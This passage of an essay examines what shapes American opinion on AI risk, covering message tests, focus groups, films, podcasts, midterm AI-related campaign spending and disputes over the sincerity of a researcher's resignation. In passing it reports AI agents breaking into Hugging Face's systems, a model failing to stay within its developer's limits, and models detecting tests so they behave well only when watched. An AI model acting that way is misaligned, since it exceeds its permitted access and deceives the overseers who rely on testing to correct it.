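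Her caution is sensible, because the critics also worry about institutions. A person can fear two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It also notes that the Zurich experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

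By 2023 warnings about existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Time that ministers spend on loss of control leaves them less time for faulty welfare software. But without the fear of extinction, the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November might not have happened, and the ministers would probably not have spent the day on welfare software instead.

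According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one version of the argument requires talk of extinction to increase hype and investment, and that increase to then draw effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the link between such talk and investment is that ChatGPT brought in the money, and the rush to build more systems then made people afraid. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

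Researchers could test the institutional claim by counting the grants, hearings and regulatory staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after May 2023. The closest evidence so far is the news counts described earlier, in which coverage of extinction had not crowded out coverage of misuse or economic harm by late 2024.

### Which warnings work best?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

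Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and worst or second worst in most groups, though they ranked fourth among respondents aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. But it only ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them are moving. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no control group, so their test can't show that the winning messages changed anyone's mind. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a strong interest in finding out what works, but no obvious interest in messages about extinction doing badly.

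Their explanation is less convincing than their ranking. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to something nobody has experienced. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. But people who read five extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study became more concerned about catastrophe. The research on death reminders is also in doubt, since a large group of laboratories failed to reproduce one of its central findings in 2022. The third reason, lack of experience, has better support.

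It fits the results of focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions while they listened to a script. In late July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

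For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

This evidence is only suggestive. The August groups contained different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not explain all of the difference. Focus groups are also small, and their members influence one another. A proper experiment would give the two versions to randomly chosen people in the same week.

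Scripts were less persuasive when they did not match participants' own experience. In July, the argument that AI is making people dumber did badly because users did not think it was happening to them, although they worried about children. Optimistic claims failed for a similar reason. Participants doubted promises of miraculous progress in health and food production, and did not see AI as an endlessly patient tutor. People in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for such rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

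### Films as evidence and as vocabulary

Experts often blame science fiction for what the public believes about AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewees complained that popular culture polarises opinion and keeps people from understanding what AI can do now. They may be right, but they had not measured this effect.

In a 2018 study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines, such as *The Terminator*, were more opposed to such weapons. The films may not be the cause, because people who already distrust military technology could be more likely to enjoy films in which it goes wrong. The researchers also reminded a randomly chosen group of respondents of these films, and the reminder mainly affected those who had watched the most science fiction.

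Bingaman and colleagues also tested film images. They showed some participants a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that attacks humanity in those films) and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* series. Others saw the household assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly robots or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. Each of the 16 combinations had only about 120 people, so the gap between the highest and lowest averages probably exaggerates the true difference.

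A menacing robot may therefore strengthen a warning without being much of an argument. The focus groups used films this way too. After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious had partly prompted this by conceding in its August script that the danger sounded like Hollywood. But participants used the films as a quick way to describe a real event, and did not give them as their reason for worrying. Rogan's comparisons with *The Terminator* probably work the same way.

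Vocabulary can still mislead. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked people to define AI. Some described computation or something that people program, but others described a sentient, autonomous being. After reading definitions of AI, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed, and the two best definitions reduced the focus on sentience. The idea of a sentient machine might have come from films, but a chatbot that writes "I" could suggest it just as easily.

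Science fiction does not push everyone in one direction either. Brewer and colleagues' survey found that frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to believe that it takes artists' jobs and steals their styles. The genre has helpful machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*, as well as murderous ones. Or it may attract people who think a lot about technology and have opinions on both its uses and its dangers.

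Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a film that made an issue matter more to the public and mobilised people. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found surprisingly little change in their opinions. Both could be true, since a film can get people talking about a danger that most of them already believed in.

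### What has anyone measured about Rogan?

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 22% of Americans surveyed had come across Rogan discussing or commenting on the news in the previous week, with young men over-represented. That figure includes people who saw only short clips, as many do, rather than whole episodes. It also covers news in general, and AI is one of his many subjects.

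No published study seems to have measured Rogan's effect on views of AI, and national polls are unlikely to reveal it. If his warnings reached all of that 22% and moved 5 in every 100 of them from "not worried" to "worried", that would be a strong effect for a podcast. But the national figure would rise by only 1.1 points, which is less than the margin of error in any of the polls discussed earlier. Men are less worried than women, and Rogan's audience is largely male, but this doesn't show that he has no influence, because his listeners might be even less worried without him.

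The best evidence about the influence of people like Rogan comes from research on politics. During the 2024 election campaign, Kirill Chmel and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for several months. Participants who could earn money by answering quizzes about the videos moved towards more liberal positions on policy. Creators who posted mainly about subjects other than politics had more influence per political video than those who posted mostly about politics, apparently because followers trusted them more.

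That last finding suggests Rogan could be persuasive about AI, since most of his audience comes for comedians, fighters and conversation. But the experiment tested months of steady exposure to creators who all leaned the same way, and Rogan is alarmed about AI in some episodes and hopeful in others. Such mixed messages might make people more interested in AI but not more afraid of it.

Even weeks of persuasion can wear off. In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers learned different facts and changed some of their opinions, but most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the changes in their opinions largely faded.

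The same method would work for Rogan's podcast. Researchers could pay one random group to hear his episode with Roman Yampolskiy and another to hear the more hopeful one with Marc Andreessen. Some people would take the offer and not listen, while others would listen without it. Suppose 60% of those offered payment for the Yampolskiy episode heard it, against 10% of a group with no offer, and worry was 3 points higher across the whole group offered payment than across the group with no offer. The effect on the people who listened because of the payment would be 3 / (0.60 − 0.10), or 6 points. If the researchers compared only listeners with non-listeners, the result could again reflect existing differences between people who choose to listen and people who don't.

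Campaign groups can already buy part of this reach. ControlAI, for example, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show *SciShow* had 1.8 million. View counts don't measure how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

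Celebrities can change what people do. In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote that she had undergone preventive surgery after a test showed a high genetic risk of breast cancer. Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena found that American women took 64% more such tests over the next three weeks. But Jolie described her own experience and a test that readers could ask for the next day. Prince Harry signed a statement about superintelligence, but he had no such experience to describe and no similar step to suggest, and nobody appears to have tested whether his signature changed any minds. Musk, one of the most famous men in the world, did not sway the conservatives in the July focus groups.

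### How much do events and experience matter?

The timing of changes in the polls suggests that famous warnings were not the main cause. Americans had already become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives by March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the resignation of Jacob Coxon and Amodei's call to slow down. Fear for humanity was no higher after that summer than a year earlier. People therefore seem to have turned against AI for reasons closer to their own lives, although the polls can't show what those reasons are.

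People's own use of chatbots is one possible reason, since more of them were using AI by then but they trusted it no more than before. Losing a job might have a stronger effect. Yotam Margalit followed Americans through the 2008 financial crisis and found that those who lost their jobs came to support welfare spending more, though the change mostly faded once they found work. But few people can be sure that they lost a job to AI, and many more will have read about it happening to others.

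Stories about identifiable victims seem to attract attention that general warnings don't. Trippenbach and colleagues found very little online search interest in "AI extinction" after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT. Search figures usually show interest relative to the highest point, so a sudden peak can make earlier interest look close to zero. People may also search for a subject out of curiosity without changing their opinion of it.

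The effects of events and warnings are hard to separate, because each makes the other more believable. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened in March 1979, twelve days before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody can say how much the film or the accident would have frightened Americans without the other. The Hugging Face break-in similarly made an old science-fiction plot seem plausible to the August focus groups, but the participants learned of it from a script, a month after OpenAI had admitted its part.

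Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of an event that happens in the middle of a survey. OpenAI made its admission on 21 July 2026. If a pollster was already questioning a random sample about AI that week, the people who answered on 20 July would be a natural control group for those who answered on 22 July.

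## Who pays to shape opinion, and are the warnings sincere?

Both sides of the argument over AI pay to shape opinion. In the 2026 midterm elections, a network that wants stricter AI rules apparently spent more than the one that technology investors founded to keep rules light. The public can trace only some of this money. President Trump has called the fear of AI a "hoax", and other critics call it a sales pitch or a way to shut out rivals. There is fairly good evidence that many of the people giving warnings believe them, and that their campaigns are more organised than they sometimes admit.

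### Two networks in the midterms

Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It wants a single national approach to AI regulation, with more freedom for the industry. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, some of which come from the groups.

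| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates don't show which side persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

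Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. His defeat is weak evidence that industry money decides elections, because the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's figures. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) nevertheless write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money "buried" him.

Four donors supplied 99% of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by 31 March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. Perplexity, whose search tool Joe Rogan jokingly proposed as president, had given another $100,000.

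Larger totals reported for the same donors include money for other causes. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million. But Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that their firm's giving included $47.5 million for a cryptocurrency super PAC, and that the firm and its founders gave $12 million to Trump's super PAC. Elon Musk, who has endorsed slowing AI down, spent more than $445 million on the election, mostly to help Republicans. That is nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined.

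On the other side, Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. His company, Anthropic, has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. The gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

### What can voters find out?

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and their advertisements must name the committee that paid. Viewers may still not realize that an advertisement is connected to AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. Its Republican and Democratic branches are called American Mission and Think Big, names that don't indicate a link to the AI industry.

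The network's full income is hard to check because it also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee's FEC filing lists receipts of $50,310,579.36 for that period. The rest may have been pledges or money for other parts of the network, but the filing doesn't show which.

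Spending can be hard to trace too. The network put more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays Sledge's reporting. If a committee reports only its payment to such a company, outsiders can't see who ultimately received the money. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, but the allegation is unproven.

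Companies can also buy media outlets. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about the technology business. The blogger thezvi responded "RIP" in *OpenAI #16*. Andreessen's firm publishes its own podcasts and republished his conversation with Rogan. Such ownership is public, but someone who sees a short clip on social media may not know about it.

### Philanthropies, fellowships and video creators

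A few rich donors also finance much of the advocacy for AI safety. Two of the best known, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz gives through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's recommended grants for 2025 included $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to both groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $660 million.

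Some of this money pays for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays them, with support from philanthropies that include Coefficient Giving. It names its funders and says they have no influence over the reporting, but an article's readers will know about the arrangement only if the newsroom mentions it. The center also publishes Transformer, so safety donors help fund its tracker of the industry's donors. Readers can check the tracker's figures against FEC records.

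Campaign groups pay for videos as well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced plans for "emotionally resonant video ads", new podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations" when it hired a director of public engagement in 2025. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos about AI risk, and ControlAI has sponsored popular YouTube channels.

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, but federal election rules don't require influencers to tell viewers that a political committee paid for a post. Even a clear sponsorship label usually names only the campaign group, not its donors.

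### "Hoax", hype and rules that shut out rivals

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". NDTV's *Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that he compared it to the investigation into his 2016 campaign's ties with Russia. Calling the danger a hoax implies that it is imaginary, that the people warning about it know this, and that they are acting together. Trump offered no evidence for the first two claims. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he thinks an AI company can be dangerous.

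Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance suspected that they would benefit from it. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’* quotes him as saying that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". If the two men mean the same rules, they can't both be right unless the companies have badly misjudged their own interests.

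Vance's suspicion has support in economic theory. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen through fixed costs, which a large company might willingly accept if they drive out smaller competitors. For example, a yearly safety audit that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million.

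Lawmakers can avoid burdening start-ups by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, by state senator Scott Wiener, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it is hard to explain as a plot against start-ups. The industry also has no common plan for regulation, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive financed opposing networks. The largest companies could still capture regulation if a single national law replaced stricter state laws with rules that suit them.

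The critics who worry most about regulatory capture often defend open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and change. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting it. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so LeCun's employer had an interest too. But his concern applies even if the warnings are sincere. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a law requiring them to be able to shut down every copy would effectively ban open models.

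A more extreme version is popular among conspiracy theorists. According to a summary on the Substack page healthranger, the anti-vaccine campaigner Mike Adams claims that OpenAI and Anthropic are manufacturing stories about rogue AI to restrict open-source models. He says that elites want to depopulate the world and fear that such models would reveal the truth about vaccines. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence against his claim that the stories are manufactured. Hugging Face, the best-known host of open-source models, was the first to report the break-in, and outside organisations later examined the agents' activity. Adams offers no comparable evidence that the attack was staged.

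### What the public thinks the companies want

Many Americans distrust AI companies' motives. In May 2026 YouGov asked 2,064 adults why they thought the companies encourage people to use AI, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also accepted kinder motives, such as advancing science and medicine or simplifying people's tasks. The margin of error was 2.7 points.

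The question was about why companies promote AI, so the answers don't show how many people think the warnings are a sales pitch. Someone who believes that Anthropic wants power could read Amodei's essay either as a bid for more power or as an honest account of what he has seen. The poll also took place four months before Trump's "hoax" remark. Two-thirds of respondents doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately, so distrust of the companies doesn't seem to lead to much faith in the officials who might regulate them.

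### What is proven about Jacob Coxon?

Critics have used Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as their main example of a manufactured scare. Pirate Wires, which covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm called DEY. had worked with him. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) set out much of the case against him. Both sites oppose the regulation he wants.

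| Allegation | Evidence for it | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| He prepared the publicity | *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before his posts, and three AI-safety advocates shared them within 15 minutes | That someone else planned his resignation or wrote his words |
| A communications firm helped him | An email of 9 September and two unnamed sources | That the firm was involved before he posted on 8 September |
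| Rich donors were behind him | A $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, and grants to groups whose staff shared his posts | That any donor paid for the resignation or knew about it |
| He hardly worked at Anthropic | A commentator's claim that he stayed less than two months | Whether this is right, since Coxon says four months |

Coxon's own answers have made the matter worse. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he replied, "Not at all." If the firm was already booking interviews for him that day, his answer was at best misleading. He later gave *The Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying that no organisation had helped promote his announcement before he posted it. He admitted asking about 10 people in a group chat to spread the posts.

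None of this shows that he was lying about AI. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not establish that his warnings were fabricated. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a researcher who has long criticised talk of AI extinction, so it doesn't work only for people who share his fear. Amuse on X describes the grants in detail but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

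Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either laboratory and used its media methods. The scholarship fits this account and contradicts the story of an engineer suddenly alarmed by the work itself. But a person who has feared something for years may be especially sincere about it.

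David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, made a better criticism on the *All-In* podcast when he asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon disclosed no hidden document or unreported accident, and when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Calling him a whistleblower therefore makes his forecast seem as authoritative as a disclosure.

### How costly are the warnings?

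A warning is better evidence of belief if someone who didn't mean it would lose more than they gained by giving it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the advocates who shared Coxon's posts, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

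A sceptic can point out that neither man ended up poor. OpenAI dropped the condition and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. Coxon also still owns OpenAI shares. At a Stanford event in November he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Researchers with their skills can find other well-paid work, and a famous resignation brings attention. But when Kokotajlo refused to sign, he didn't know that OpenAI would back down, so his refusal is still evidence of sincerity. Coxon's shares don't clearly give him a reason to exaggerate, because the regulation he wants could make them worth less.

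The warnings are also old, which is another reason to doubt that companies invented them to sell products. Alan Turing gave his in 1951, when he had no product to sell. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote privately to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Private messages are better evidence of belief than speeches because their writers have no public audience to impress.

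Sceptics reply that an old idea can still be useful to a new company. Fear of Google helped Altman and Musk justify founding a rival, and a laboratory that says its work could decide humanity's fate can attract talented staff and investors. The warnings can still be sincere, because people easily come to believe things that make their ambitions look noble. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps justify pushing ahead.

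Companies have also done things that cost them money, which suggests their warnings are not just advertising. OpenAI twice paused training in 2026, and Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that it had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

However, a company whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks after it resumed training, so it appeared more restrained than it was. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI took its security failures seriously. But a carmaker would also withdraw a model with faulty brakes, so the pauses are little evidence of whether OpenAI's executives expect extinction.

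Employees' behaviour may be more revealing. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million that he had planned to give to Leading the Future's network. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the staff's pressure on him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported Coxon in public and added that the company had no plan yet. That admission is unlikely to have been marketing.

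### Does a bad motive make a warning false?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An honest expert would be 80% likely to warn of it if it were real and 20% likely if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the chance to about 31%. A salesman who would give the same warning in either case leaves it at 10%. Finding out that he is such a salesman is a good reason to ignore his warning, but not to think the danger less likely than before he spoke.

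The same reasoning applies to reassurances about AI. Andreessen profits if people trust AI, so his optimism deserves some skepticism, but his arguments may still be right. Sincerity doesn't make a claim true either, because an honest expert can be mistaken, and friends who share a mistake can spread it effectively.

Evidence about how AI systems behave would be more useful for judging the warnings than evidence about the people giving them. Outside researchers could test whether models pursue aims their developers never intended, and whether methods that control today's models still work on more capable ones. Whether or not the people giving the warnings are sincere, repeated failures in these tests would support them, and years of stronger models staying within their limits would count against them. But the tests would have to resemble ordinary use very closely, because otherwise a model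 that behaves well only when tested could pass. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them.
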